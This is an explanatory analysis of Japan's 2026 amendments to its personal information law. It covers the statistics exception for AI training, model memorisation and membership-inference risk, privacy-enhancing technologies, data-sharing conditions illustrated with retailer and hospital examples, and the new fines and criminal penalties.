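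The witnesses' other concern was membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or something close to it, and measures how high a probability the model assigns to it. An unusually high probability suggests that the model was trained on the record. To judge what is unusual, a careful attacker trains comparison models, some with the record and some without. The attack may reveal no new text, but confirming that a record was used can still expose sensitive information. If a developer trained a model only on an addiction clinic's files, anyone who learned that a person's file was included would also learn that the person went to the clinic.

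Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version of this attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, including many comparison models, on a public collection of web text. The attack had limited success under realistic conditions, with an area under the curve (AUC) below 0.7. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

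That result gives the government's position some support. An attacker who is wrong so often can't tell much about any particular person, and few attackers can afford to train a set of comparison models. But the result is an average over many texts, so it can hide a few unusual ones that are much easier to detect, and the models were small by commercial standards. Developers usually train a model on each page of a huge web crawl only once or a few times, but they may train repeatedly on a small set of specialised records. Records that hospitals or recruitment sites provide for a specialised model could therefore be easier to detect than a blog post used to train a general one.

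### The government's reply

The government relied mostly on the definition of making statistics, which it said requires a business to process a mass of personal information until the result is no longer information about an individual. The Act already has two categories of processed data. Pseudonymised information doesn't identify anyone unless combined with other information, and anonymised information should be impossible to turn back into the original. The government said the results of making statistics are more general than either, so the risk of re-identification was extremely low.

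This is true of a table of averages, but whether it is true of a trained model is the point in dispute. The witnesses complained that a model may still contain information about individuals after training, and a legal requirement that it shouldn't doesn't remove that information. Anonymised information is safer in one respect, because a business has to process the records before it can call them anonymised. Under the new exception, a developer can train on raw records and find out only afterwards, if at all, what personal information the model still contains.

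The government offered two further protections. First, the Commission's rules would require measures to prevent anyone from restoring the original data. Second, anyone who improperly restored it would break the law by wrongfully acquiring personal information, and using the restored data for another purpose would breach the terms of the exception. The second protection may deter a company that has a business to lose, but it will do little to stop an anonymous attacker abroad who has downloaded the model. It also doesn't cover a user who asks an innocent question and gets a stranger's diagnosis in reply, since that user hasn't done anything improper.

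The government accepted that no general technique can show that a model has completely erased the personal information it learned. It concluded that there should be no advance screening or compulsory outside audit, and that the Commission should rely on guidelines, proper agreements between the parties and investigations after the event. One could as easily conclude the opposite, because if nobody can properly check a finished model, there is more reason to check the data and the training method beforehand. The government argued that screening would defeat the purpose of the reform, which was to get more data into use. That argument explains its priorities but does not answer the technical objection.

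### What privacy-enhancing technologies can do

According to Watanabe, the government repeatedly indicated that the rules and guidelines would steer businesses towards deleting, pseudonymising or otherwise treating sensitive information before sharing it or training on it. Watanabe sees this as a continuation of the Commission's 2023 warning to OpenAI. The government also said that Japan was technically strong in privacy-enhancing technologies, and that the Commission would study how well they work and how to get businesses to adopt them.

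These technologies do quite different jobs, and only some of them bear on memorisation. Differential privacy is the one that addresses it most directly. The developer limits how much any single record can influence the model and adds random noise during training, so that the outcome is nearly the same whether or not the record was there. For a training method M, any set S of possible outcomes, and two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, it requires

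$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less an attacker can learn from the model about whether the record was used. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. If ε is zero and δ is negligible, no record makes a difference, so the model has learned nothing from the data.

Training with differential privacy makes a model less capable. *VaultGemma* (Google, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that was trained this way from the start, with ε no greater than 2. When Google gave it 50 tokens from its training documents, the model showed no detectable sign of having memorised the next 50. However, it was only about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. This kind of training also needs a lot of extra computing, and the noise it adds most harms what the model learns about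 small groups, such as patients with rare diseases.

Google's guarantee was also limited because it applied to each stretch of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The model would in effect not know a fact about somebody that appeared in only one stretch, but it could still learn a fact that appeared in many. A developer using hospital or recruitment data would want to protect all of a person's records together, which requires more noise.

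Secure computation lets a company analyse data while it stays encrypted, so the company never sees the original records. This would have suited the three recruitment sites, none of which wants to show its customer files to a competitor. But secure computation can make a calculation many times slower, which is acceptable for a simple statistical analysis but hardly for training a large language model. Federated learning keeps each organisation's data where it is. Each hospital, for example, trains the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The hospitals need their own computing power and compatible records, and somebody may be able to reconstruct parts of the data from the changes.

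Neither method stops a model from memorising records, because a model trained on encrypted records or inside a hospital can learn the same things as one trained without these protections. The methods address another serious concern, which is what happens to the raw records on the way to the developer. A company that announces it uses "privacy-enhancing technologies" may therefore have done nothing about memorisation, the problem the witnesses raised.

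Synthetic data consists of invented records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. A developer can train on them without using real patients' files, but someone must first generate them from real records. That usually requires another model, which may reproduce a real person's record almost exactly. The more carefully the model's makers prevent such copying, the more likely they are to lose the rare cases that a medical researcher may be looking for.

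Masking software finds names and other sensitive details in the training data and blanks them out. It is fairly cheap and sensible, but it can remove too much or too little. It may delete the name of a disease because it is also a surname, and leave in a description of "the town's only female judge". A filter on the model's answers can similarly stop users from seeing a telephone number that the model has produced, but the number is still in the model. If the developer has released the model for download, anyone can run it without the filter.

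The remaining method is unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model forget particular data. The reliable way is to retrain the model from the beginning without that data, which could cost as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model until it stops producing the information. But a model that passes testing may still produce the information under more persistent questioning, so testing doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it, a gap the government conceded.

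Watanabe advises combining the methods: cleaning the data before sharing it, protecting it during training, filtering the model's answers, and continuing to check the model afterwards. That seems technically sound, but expensive for a small company. Both houses asked the government to consider incentives for using these technologies. The House of Councillors also wanted the government to study and promote them, and asked that measures against identification take full account of the risk that a model may identify particular people or infer sensitive facts about them. In Watanabe's reading, a business will have to test its model's output as well as clean the training data.

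### When some link to a person remains

The Diet also discussed what happens if a developer does all this but the training data can still be linked to individuals. The data might include an unusual combination of characteristics that points to one person, free text that the masking software misread, or a record that a membership inference attack can detect. On its face, Article 2(13) requires that the result not be information about an individual, however much effort the developer made. The government answered that a developer who had taken the necessary processing steps and reasonable technical measures would not automatically be in breach, or liable to an administrative fine, if some link to individuals remained.

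A strict reading would put most language models outside the exception, because no developer can promise that a large model has memorised nothing. Yet the government had told the Diet that the exception covered AI development. Ordinary security law similarly doesn't treat every breach as proof that the protections were inadequate. The answer also gives developers a reason to spend money on protection, since they will want to be able to show later what they did.

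Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the statement that the risk is extremely low because the results are not about individuals. In effect, the government gave two standards. The first requires the model to be free of information about individuals, and the second requires the developer to have made reasonable efforts to achieve that. A large model can meet only the second. By offering it, the government in effect accepted that the witnesses were partly right and decided who should bear the remaining risk. A careful developer may escape a penalty even though a person whose diagnosis appears in a chatbot's answer has lost some privacy.

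How good this trade-off is depends on what the Commission accepts as reasonable. If it expects developers to test their models for memorised records, and to use differential privacy or careful deletion where the data is sensitive, the risk to most people should be small. If it accepts a name filter alone, the protection will be weak and a breach will be hard to prove.

The answer also leaves open the legal status of the model itself. A business that receives records under the exception can't normally pass them on, and Miyake warns that licensing a trained model to a customer isn't automatically exempt from this ban. Whether the ban applies depends on how much of the original data the model retains and how easily somebody could recover it. A developer that trained a model lawfully might therefore still face a claim that it passed on personal data by selling the model.

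## April 2026: collecting and sharing data without consent

The bill of 7 April 2026 created two ways for a project that counts as making statistics to get data without consent. The collection route, in Article 30-2(1), lets a business collect sensitive personal information that is public when collected. The sharing route, in Articles 30-2(5) and 31-3, lets one organisation give data, public or not, to another that will make the statistics.

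The difference matters most for medical records. A hospital can give a developer a patient's file through the sharing route, but the developer can't use the collection route to take it from the hospital's computer, because the file isn't public. Watanabe warns businesses not to confuse the two routes, which is easy to do when reading short summaries of the bill. For example, MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026) describes easier use of sensitive personal data for statistical purposes, including AI training, without separating collection from sharing.

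The government argued that data had to move more easily between organisations for Japan to make good use of AI, and that people's rights needed proper protection at the same time. One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Amendments to the APPI* (2026) gives these as the bill's two aims. In an April commentary, Watanabe and three colleagues explain that AI development had quickly raised demand for data that includes personal information, while illegal collection, the trade in name lists and the unnoticed capture of people's faces had raised the risk of harm. The minister's example of pancreatic cancer scans fits the government's case well, but the statistics exception isn't limited to projects of such obvious public value. A company can use either route for a purely commercial product.

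### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

The collection route lifts the consent requirement in Article 20(2) for sensitive information that is public when the business collects it. Watanabe's examples are an illness or a belief that people mention on their own public profiles, and sensitive details in newspaper articles or published interviews. A business can't use the route for details it gets from a closed database, even if they are also public elsewhere.

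These examples understate the change, because the Act already lets a business collect sensitive information that the person concerned or the press has made public. Developers can now also collect sensitive information that anyone else has made public, such as a forum post about a named colleague's cancer. The condition as Watanabe describes it doesn't depend on who posted the information, so developers no longer have to check that before collecting it.

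Under the same wording, a patient list that hackers stole from a clinic and posted on an open website would also seem to count as public. The Act's separate ban on obtaining personal information by improper means might apply to a developer who knew where the list came from, but a developer whose crawler copies millions of pages wouldn't know. The timing rule also limits what people can do by deleting their posts. If someone deletes a post about their depression on Tuesday, the fact that it is no longer public won't alone get it removed from a dataset that a developer collected on Monday.

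The business must collect the information only to make statistics or to supply it to others through the sharing route. A developer that wants the same pages for both a language model and a service that looks people up fails this condition. Watanabe adds that a business can't collect information for statistics and later use it for something else.

Before collecting anything, the business must publish its name and a description of the statistics it will make, or state that it will supply the information to others for that purpose. The Commission's rules will add items and set the form. In Watanabe's view, a vague line in a privacy policy about possibly sharing data with contractors won't be enough.

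The business must keep the notice up for as long as it holds the information, including copies and processed versions. If it changes what it is doing, it must publish the change first, though it can announce a new company name promptly afterwards. This is little work for a one-off survey of health trends, but it could be a burden for AI developers, who often alter their training data and find new uses for a model partway through a project. Watanabe thinks developers will have to keep their notices in line with what they are doing.

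The collection route doesn't require a written agreement, since a business that copies public web pages has nobody to sign one with. Instead, Article 30-2(4) allows the business to handle the data only as its notice describes. A business that has announced a study of health trends can't use the posts it collects to assess job applicants, and its research department can't pass them to its sales department.

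The business can't normally give the information to anyone outside either. It can do so where a law provides for it, or through the sharing route if its notice said that it would. A company could therefore crawl the web to supply AI developers, but a developer that received the material couldn't use the sharing route to pass it on.

Article 30-2(14) also imposes the Act's duties to keep data secure and to supervise staff and contractors. Those duties normally cover only personal data, which the Act defines as personal information in a searchable database. The drafters presumably added this paragraph because a raw crawl may not be in such a database yet.

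If the business had a second purpose or had no notice in place when it collected the information, the exception never applied, and the business breached Article 20(2) by collecting sensitive information without consent. If it misuses the information afterwards, it breaches Article 30-2. One Asia Lawyers reproduces two examples from the Commission. In one, a business sells the sensitive information as it stands, without making any statistics. In the other, a business uses the information to deliver advertising for paying clients. Either business could face an administrative fine.

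### Sharing data between organisations

The sharing route lifts the Act's usual limit on using information beyond its stated purpose (Article 18) and its requirement for consent before information is given to a third party (Article 27(1)). The recipient must be a public body or a business that the Act covers, and a recipient abroad must meet an extra standard. The route covers private and sensitive records, and this became the main subject of dispute in the Diet.

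| Condition | Who must meet it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient needs the data and will use it only for making statistics | Recipient, but the provider's handover depends on it | The exception doesn't apply, so the provider needed consent |
| Public notice before the handover | Both | The provider needed consent |
| Written agreement | Both | The provider needed consent |
| Notice kept current | Recipient; both must announce a change of project | Breach of the Act, and possibly loss of the exception |
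| Use only within the notice | Recipient | Order, and possibly a fine |
| No passing on | Recipient | Order, and possibly a fine |
| Security, and supervision of staff and contractors | Recipient | The Commission can step in, but the fine doesn't cover security failures |

The requirement that the recipient need the data somewhat limits what a provider can share. The government later told the Diet that a provider breaks the law if it carelessly hands over names that the project plainly doesn't need and that the provider could easily delete. The requirement still protects people less than a general duty to remove names would, because the provider has to judge what is plainly unnecessary.

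The written agreement is less demanding. According to Watanabe, it only has to make clear that the handover takes place under Article 30-2(5), and it can be electronic. Baker McKenzie (2026) advises companies that plan to use the exception to review their agreements with recipients and add explicit wording. Watanabe also suggests specifying the items of data, how the recipient may handle them, the bans on other uses and on passing the data on, and the security measures, so that the contract matches the duties the recipient will have by law.

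If the recipient wants to make different statistics from the same records, Article 30-2(7) requires both it and the provider to publish the change beforehand, which in effect gives the provider a veto.

It is less clear who must keep the original notice up. In Watanabe's summary, Article 30-2(6) puts this duty on the recipient, but Watanabe also counts it among the provider's burdens, so a cautious provider would leave its own notice up too. Watanabe also says that without continuous notice the parties lose the exception, which makes the handover a breach of Article 27(1). That seems too harsh if the lapse comes after the handover. If a provider met every condition in March and the recipient's web page disappeared in October, it is more natural to say that the recipient breached its own duty than that the provider broke the law in March.

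Data can move through the sharing route only once. The recipient can't use the route to give the records, or any copies or processed versions of them, to a third organisation. Articles 30-2(10) and 30-2(11) also prohibit most other ways of passing them on, although the recipient can still hire contractors under adapted rules. This is probably the most important protection in the sharing route, because the people in the records never agreed to the handover and every further copy would be harder for them or the Commission to trace.

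Article 31-3 extends the sharing route to personally referable information, such as browsing histories linked to cookie IDs. If the recipient needs the information to make statistics, the article removes the provider's duty to check that people have consented. But a recipient that acquires the information as personal data takes on the same duties over notice, use, onward sharing and security. Watanabe thinks this closes a loophole, since companies could otherwise keep data just short of counting as personal data and circulate it freely.

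### Three retailers and a model developer

Suppose a supermarket chain, a pharmacy chain and a furniture retailer all want better forecasts of what people will buy. Each has millions of loyalty card records, but only for the kinds of goods it sells. A developer offers to train one model on all three sets of records and sell the forecasts to the three retailers and to other shops.

They first agree on the model's purpose, which is to predict how much of each product people will buy in a given kind of neighbourhood in a given week. Its output describes demand in general, so training it probably counts as making statistics. The furniture retailer also wants the developer to identify customers who are about to move house, so the retailer can send them offers. The others have to refuse, because those results would be about individuals, and the developer would no longer be using the records only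 for making statistics.

Next, the retailers decide what to hand over. The forecasts need dates, products, prices, shops and perhaps age groups, but not names or street addresses, so the retailers delete those. The records are still personal data without names, which is why the retailers need the exception. The chemists also hold prescriptions, which are sensitive. The sharing route doesn't rule out prescriptions, but the chemists would have to explain why a sales forecast needs them and would do better to leave them out.

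Each retailer and the developer then publish notices that name both of them and describe the model. The four can sign one contract or three separate ones, as long as it is clear that each transfer takes place under Article 30-2(5). If the furniture retailer sends its records a week before its notice appears, it has given personal data to a third party without consent. The supermarket and the chemists, who waited, should still be within the law.

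In a guide from May 2026, Watanabe says that turning received data into training material for the recipient's own AI model falls outside the exception. Elsewhere, Watanabe accepts that training a general model can count as making statistics. The two statements are consistent if the objection is to diverting data that the parties shared for something else, such as an industry report. The notice should therefore describe the model from the start, including the developer's plan to sell forecasts to other shops.

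The developer can now probably combine the three sets of records and train on individual purchases, which it couldn't safely do as a contractor. It is less certain whether the developer is allowed to work out which supermarket customers also shop at the chemists, and Watanabe thinks it isn't. The retailers can largely avoid this question if each replaces its loyalty card numbers with random codes before handing over its records.

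Eight months later, the developer realises that the records would also help it predict how many staff a shop needs. Before it can use them for this, it has to publish a new description, and so does each retailer whose records it wants to use. The supermarket refuses because it sells a staffing tool of its own. The developer can go ahead only with the records from the chemists and the furniture retailer.

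A consultancy then offers to buy the pooled records for a study of household spending. The developer can't sell them, even though the study would also count as making statistics. It also can't show the chemists' records to the supermarket. The consultancy would have to make its own arrangements with each of the three retailers. The developer can sell its forecasts freely, since figures that have no link to particular people fall outside the Act. Selling the model is riskier, because it may have retained some of the records.

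The conditions Watanabe lists don't include a deadline for deleting the records. But the developer has to keep its notice posted and comply with it as long as it holds the records or any copy, so it has a reason to delete them once the model works.

Nobody asks the customers for their consent at any stage, and the conditions don't include a chance to opt out. Customers who read the notices will learn that the shops have shared purchase records, but not necessarily whether their own were included. Few people read such notices, so in practice customers will depend on journalists, consumer groups and the Commission to notice if something looks wrong.

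### When hiring a contractor is easier

The retailers could still hire the developer as a contractor, in which case they wouldn't have to publish a notice or sign an agreement under Article 30-2(5). But each would have to supervise the developer under Article 25, which means choosing it carefully, signing a suitable contract and monitoring how it handles the data. Even if a trade association picks the developer for all of them, each retailer must still supervise it. Under the sharing route, the developer is an independent third party and the retailers have no duty to supervise it.

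Watanabe says the exception shifts burdens and doubts that it will always reduce the total. Watanabe advises businesses to ask first whether a contractor would be enough, because then they wouldn't need the exception.

A contractor would be enough if the furniture retailer only wanted an analysis of its own sales, or if the three retailers only wanted combined totals by region and age group. The Act adds no extra conditions for sensitive data when a business hires a contractor to analyse data it already holds lawfully, such as the chemists' own prescriptions. Watanabe expects that notices and agreements for sensitive data may need more detail under the sharing route. A contract also doesn't oblige the chemists to tell their competitors whom they are working with.

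The exception makes more sense when the developer wants to use the data for its own purposes. A contractor can't use its clients' data to train a model for other customers, and the bill makes this limit a direct legal duty. The exception also suits projects that analyse individual records from several companies together. Comparing the paperwork matters less for these projects, because hiring a contractor wouldn't allow them at all.

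Where both options are open, the better choice depends largely on how the companies organise themselves. If thirty retailers belong to a trade association that drafts one notice and one agreement for all of them, using the exception could well be less work than having each retailer supervise the same contractor separately. If each retailer insists on its own wording, they may spend more on notices than they save on supervision. Watanabe would also consider who will use the results and whether the data will leave Japan.

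The saving on supervision is smaller than it looks, though. In the House of Councillors, the government had to explain what would happen if a provider believed that a recipient was developing AI within the exception, when the recipient was really building profiles of individuals. The government answered that a provider that had taken proper care would probably escape a fine, but that one that had simply accepted the recipient's word might not. Watanabe therefore recommends that providers:

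- get the recipient's purpose, data needs and safeguards in writing;
- keep a record of having checked them;
- reserve the right to audit the recipient;
- check from time to time that the recipient is doing what the notice describes.

That is close to supervising a contractor, so a retailer would be mistaken to choose the sharing route in order to stop worrying about the developer.

### Other changes to the consent rules

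The bill also relaxed consent requirements in some situations unrelated to making statistics. These changes apply to using information beyond its stated purpose, collecting sensitive information and giving personal data to third parties, though the research exception works slightly differently in each case.

A business will no longer need consent to handle personal data in ways that plainly aren't against the person's wishes and so don't harm their rights or interests. This mainly covers handling that is clearly unavoidable in carrying out a contract with that person. One Asia Lawyers repeat the Commission's example of a hotel booking website that gives the hotel the guest's name. Another example is a bank that sends money abroad and has to tell the receiving bank who the sender is. Requiring formal consent in such cases protects nobody, since a guest who books a room expects the hotel to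 know about it.

The Commission's rules will define the other cases. Watanabe and colleagues argue that the test is what the person could reasonably expect, not what is convenient for the business, and that a line buried in general terms and conditions doesn't make anything plain. A guest who books a hotel through a website expects it to send the booking to the hotel, but not to a local restaurant that wants to advertise. Without that limit, the exception could override the consent rule in many cases.

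The bill also widens the exceptions for protecting life, body or property, for public health and for the healthy upbringing of children. Until now, these have applied only when it is difficult to get consent. Businesses have tended to take this to mean that they can't reach the person, have no time to ask, or are dealing with someone who can't decide. The bill adds cases where there are reasonable grounds for not getting consent. Watanabe and colleagues say this covers situations where a business could ask for consent, but legally requiring it would be wrong or would defeat the purpose. They mention child protection, disaster response and emergency medicine. For example, a clinic that suspects a parent of hurting a child can usually reach the parent easily, but asking permission to share its suspicions might put the child in more danger.

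"Reasonable grounds" is a vague test that a business could interpret too broadly. Watanabe and colleagues suggest weighing the urgency, the public benefit, whether there are alternatives and how badly the disclosure could hurt the person, then recording the reasons.

Finally, the bill counts hospitals and other medical institutions as research institutions. Without consent, the existing Article 27(1), quoted in March 2026 slides for a government panel on health reform, lets a research institution give personal data to a joint research partner, and lets other organisations give a research institution data it needs for research. Neither exception applies if disclosure could unfairly harm people's rights or interests. An ordinary city hospital can therefore already give records to a university that needs them for research. Once it counts as a research institution, it will also be able to receive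 records from others for research, and to share its own with a joint research partner that isn't a research institution, such as a drug company. But Watanabe and colleagues warn that a company can't turn product development or sales into research by signing a "joint research" contract with a hospital, because the exception depends on what the partners actually do.

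## April 2026: fines, orders and criminal penalties

The bill of 7 April 2026 created the Act's first administrative fine, to take away the money that violators can currently keep if they stop when told to. The bill also made it easier for the Commission to issue orders and raised the criminal penalties.

The Commission imposes the fine (*kachōkin*, which some English summaries translate as "surcharge") by its own order, without needing a prosecutor to take up the case. The fine isn't a criminal punishment. It will apply only to violations after the main parts of the law take effect, but Watanabe and colleagues warn that a company that continues an old scheme past that date could owe a fine for the later part.

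### Conduct that can lead to a fine

The Commission's January policy listed five kinds of conduct:

- giving personal information to someone who is likely to use it for something illegal or for unjust discrimination;
- using personal information at the request of such a person;
- obtaining personal information by deceit or other improper means, and then using it;
- giving personal data to a third party without the consent that Article 27(1) requires;
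- taking data obtained under the statistics exception and using it for something else, or passing it on.

PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), a newsletter on the enacted law, describes much the same conduct in Article 148-3, in four categories.

The first kind includes a broker that sells a list of names to a buyer who supplies fraudsters. The second would include an analytics firm that searches its own files for elderly people living alone, for a client who clearly means to swindle them.

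A company can also owe a fine if it takes money to stop a violation. For example, if a website publishes the names and addresses of people who have gone bankrupt and charges them to remove the details, those charges count as a gain from the violation.

The last item on the list matters most for AI developers. According to Watanabe, the government told the Diet that the fine was one of the safeguards for the statistics exception. It also said that even glancing at the data for another purpose would be unlawful. But the fine won't help if a developer's employee looks up a neighbour in a set of hospital records, because the developer earns nothing from it.

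### The conditions and the amount

A violation on the list leads to a fine only if four further conditions all hold:

- the company received money or some other benefit for the conduct, or for stopping it;
- the conduct involved information about more than 1,000 people;
- the company failed to take due care to prevent it;
- the harm to people's rights and interests was more than minor.

The fine then equals what the company received, regardless of its turnover, so a large company and a small one that sell the same list at the same price owe the same amount. PwC Legal Japan notes that a Cabinet order will set the detailed method of calculation. The formula starts from the payment rather than the profit, so the fine will probably be closer to the sale price.

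A company pays more if the Commission has fined it before and less if it reports its own violation. Watanabe describes both adjustments without giving the rates. A small reduction wouldn't give a company much reason to come forward, since it may never get caught if it keeps quiet.

The fine's cost to a company also depends on whether it is tax-deductible. In its tax request for fiscal 2027, the Commission asked the government to stop companies deducting the fine, or charges for paying it late, from their taxable income. It argued that a deduction would defeat the purpose of the fine, and that fines under other laws already can't be deducted. If a company earns ¥12 million from an illegal sale, pays 30% tax on it and then pays a ¥12 million fine, it ends up ¥3.6 million worse off than if it had never made the sale. A deduction would give it back that ¥3.6 million in tax, leaving it where it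 started.

### Forty thousand patient records

Suppose a hospital group uses the sharing route to give a developer records on 40,000 patients, to train a model that forecasts demand for hospital beds. Both publish their notices and sign the agreement. A year later, the developer sells the unaltered records to a marketing company for ¥12 million, or ¥300 per patient.

Selling the records breaks the terms of the exception. The developer took money for them, and 40,000 is far above the threshold of 1,000. The records include diagnoses, so the harm is not minor. The developer's directors approved the sale, so they can't claim to have tried to prevent it. The Commission can therefore order the developer to pay ¥12 million. This amount does not depend on the developer's turnover.

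If the records covered 900 people, the developer would receive ¥270,000 at the same price, and the Commission couldn't fine it. The sale would still be illegal, and the Commission could still issue a recommendation and perhaps an order. A prosecutor could also bring charges, because the crime of wrongfully providing a database doesn't depend on how many people are in it. A seller might try to avoid a fine by selling 900 records at a time. The Commission would presumably treat a run of sales to one buyer as a single violation, but sales to ten unconnected buyers would be harder to treat that way.

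**A developer that made no profit** could still owe money, depending on why it made none. If it gave the records away, it would owe nothing because it received nothing, although the patients would have lost just as much privacy. If it swapped them for another company's data, that data would probably count as a benefit. If it sold them for ¥12 million after spending ¥15 million on preparing them, it would probably still owe ¥12 million despite its loss.

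The outcome is less clear if the developer uses the records to improve a hiring tool instead of selling them. This also breaks the terms of the exception, but customers are paying for the tool, and only an unknown part of what they pay is due to the patients' records. Watanabe expects it to be difficult to establish or estimate how much of a company's income a violation caused. This could be a serious weakness in the fine for AI companies, which often want data for training more than for resale.

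**If the developer showed due care** and the Commission accepts that it did, there is no fine, even though the developer still has the ¥12 million. This could happen if a sales manager sold the records under a contract that described them as market statistics, but the developer had restricted access to the records, trained its staff, found the sale in a routine audit and ended it the same day. PwC Legal Japan explains that the test covers the whole period of the violation, so a developer that found the sale in March and let the contract run until June would have a much weaker defence.

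### What counts as due care

Nobody can yet say exactly how much care is enough. The government told the Diet that it would depend on the size of the business, the kind and amount of information, and how the business handles it. The government also promised guidance. Watanabe expects the Commission to look at how a company screens new projects, controls access, writes its contracts, trains its staff and audits the results. Watanabe also recommends that directors take part in decisions on the riskiest projects.

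Under the January policy, a company avoids the fine if the Commission accepts that it did not neglect due care. PwC Legal Japan instead describes the enacted condition as a finding that the company failed to take care, which suggests that the company would get the benefit of the doubt. If the January wording is the better guide, a company that took care but kept no records of it could be fined. Companies have good reason to keep such records under either wording.

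A provider can owe a fine because of what its recipient does. If the developer never meant to forecast demand for beds and wanted the records to build profiles of individual patients, the exception never applied. The hospital group would then have given personal data to a third party without consent, which is itself on the list. According to the government's answer in the House of Councillors, simply believing the developer wouldn't count as due care.

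The hospital group's fine would equal whatever the developer paid it for the records, so a payment of ¥8 million would mean a fine of ¥8 million. If the group supplied the records free, it would owe nothing, though it would still have broken the law. The fine therefore mainly deters providers that sell data. This makes some sense, because a provider has a reason not to question a paying customer too closely. But a public hospital that shares records free gets much less incentive to check.

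Watanabe recommends written assurances and audit rights for any handover, and also suggests asking whether the recipient is technically able to keep the data confidential. The contract should also require the recipient to report and correct violations, and should let the provider end the arrangement. A hospital's lawyers can easily draft those clauses. They will find it harder to judge whether a developer's account of its training process is true, and a small hospital may have to pay someone to do that.

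### Quicker orders

The Commission will also be able to issue orders sooner. Uga explains that, after a recommendation, the Commission will no longer need an imminent infringement to issue an order, because a risk of harm to important rights will be enough. It will be able to issue an emergency order when an infringement is imminent, whereas today it has to wait until serious harm has happened.

Suppose a broker advertises a list of people who have fallen for an investment fraud. Under the new rules, if the Commission could show that harm was imminent, it could issue an emergency order before the broker found a buyer.

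Uga would have gone further and dropped the recommendation stage altogether. Information that gets onto the internet is almost impossible to remove completely, so a delay of a few weeks can make an order pointless. Uga adds that the Commission would keep its flexibility because it could still use informal guidance and advice in milder cases. Dropping the stage seems right for leaks and illegal sales, where speed matters most. A recommendation is more useful where the rules are unclear, since it gives a company that has made an honest mistake a chance to explain itself.

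The revised Article 148 will also let the Commission order a violator to notify the people affected, publish what happened or take other steps to protect them. Watanabe and colleagues expect orders to specify whom the violator must notify, what it must say and by when. This could help people more than the fine, which goes to the state. Patients who know that a marketing company has their diagnoses can complain, watch out for suspicious calls or sue. The Commission had already dropped the collective lawsuits that might have won them compensation.

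Article 148-2 covers companies that make a violation possible without committing it themselves, such as the cloud company that hosts an illegal database or the search engine that leads people to it. The Commission will have a legal basis for asking them to help stop the violation, but it can't order them to. Uga calls this a step forward but would have allowed orders, because these companies are in effect supporting a serious infringement. Watanabe and colleagues note that it is unclear how far a company has to comply and whether a customer could sue it for doing so, so a cautious host might well wait for a court order.

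In supplementary resolutions, which Watanabe reproduces, both houses called on the Commission to issue emergency orders and fines without delay when lists end up with criminals. They also asked for more staff and money for the Commission. Without these, the lower thresholds may not make much difference, because someone has to notice the broker's advertisement before the Commission can act.

### Heavier criminal penalties

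Many violations of the Act become crimes only when the violator disobeys an order from the Commission. A company that breaks the rules can avoid prosecution by waiting for the order and then obeying it. Uga thinks this does little to deter violations and welcomes two changes that let prosecutors act without an order.

The first change broadens the existing crime of providing or stealing a database of personal information. Prosecutors currently have to show that the offender sought a wrongful gain. Under the new law, intent to harm somebody will also be enough. An employee who posts colleagues' health records online in revenge could therefore be guilty even without making any money.

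The second is a new crime of obtaining personal information by deception, violence or threats, or by interfering with the holder's control over it. The offender must again want to make a wrongful gain or cause harm. At present, the law mostly applies when people pass information on or misuse it. A man who gets his former wife's address from a clinic by phoning and pretending to be from an insurance company will commit the new crime as soon as he has the address, if he means to harm her.

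Watanabe and colleagues think that interfering with the holder's control could include getting round access restrictions, exceeding one's permissions on a work computer or exploiting a software flaw. Copying public pages wouldn't normally involve any of these, but a developer that broke through a login page to collect members' profiles would risk prosecution. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer wanted a wrongful gain, and the developer would argue that training a commercial model is an ordinary business purpose. A recipient that lied to a hospital to get records under the statistics exception would have a much weaker argument.

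Two guides from Watanabe's firm, one on the April bill and one on the law as promulgated in July, differ on the new maximum penalties.

| Offence | Existing maximum | New maximum (April guide) | New maximum (July guide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongfully providing or stealing personal information | 1 year in prison or ¥500,000 | 3 years or ¥5 million | 2 years or ¥1 million |
| Obtaining personal information by deception, violence, threats or interference | No separate crime | 1 year or ¥1 million | 2 years or ¥1 million |
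| Lying to a data broker about who is buying and why (a non-criminal penalty) | None | ¥100,000 | ¥100,000 |

The guides also differ on Article 176. Watanabe and colleagues describe it as the penalty for officials who pass on confidential information, whose maximum rises from two years or ¥1 million to three years or ¥2 million. In the July guide, Watanabe connects it with disobeying the Commission's orders and mentions an increase but gives no figures. The Diet passed the government's bill unamended, so a late change can't explain these differences, and at least one guide must be wrong on each point. Readers who need the exact maximum can find it in the official gazette. According to both guides, the penalties for providing or stealing personal information go up, and the crime of obtaining it by deception is new.

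### Too small and too narrow?

Opposition members in both houses complained that the fine was too low and covered too little, as Watanabe reports. The complaint about the amount is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let G be the gain from a violation and p the chance that the Commission discovers it and imposes the fine. A fine equal to the gain leaves the violator with an average profit of

$$G-pG=(1-p)G$$

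This is above zero unless the Commission catches every violation. If it catches one in four, the developer that sells patient records for ¥12 million can expect to keep ¥9 million on average. The sale would stop being worthwhile only if the fine reached ¥48 million, or G divided by p. In practice the expected gain is somewhat smaller, because the violator also risks prosecution, a ruined reputation and a higher fine next time. Still, the Commission's small staff is unlikely to catch everyone. In its tax request, the Commission describes the aim only as reducing the incentive to break the law.

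Uga, interviewed on 28 May 2026, before the final vote, also thought the amount was mild. In the European Union and China, the maximum can depend on turnover, which Uga said makes companies plan for the worst case even though regulators often charge far less. Uga still viewed the bill favourably overall. Foreign observers have often called Japanese laws toothless, and Uga most valued the bill's move towards effective enforcement.

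The argument about the fine's scope was mostly about security. The Japanese Communist Party's members in the House of Councillors said that serious leaks usually come from poor security, so leaving security failures out would greatly weaken the fine as a deterrent. Uga argues that companies that paid for proper protection have good reason to find this exclusion unfair, because a rival can spend almost nothing on security, undercut them, leak its customers' data and keep everything it saved.

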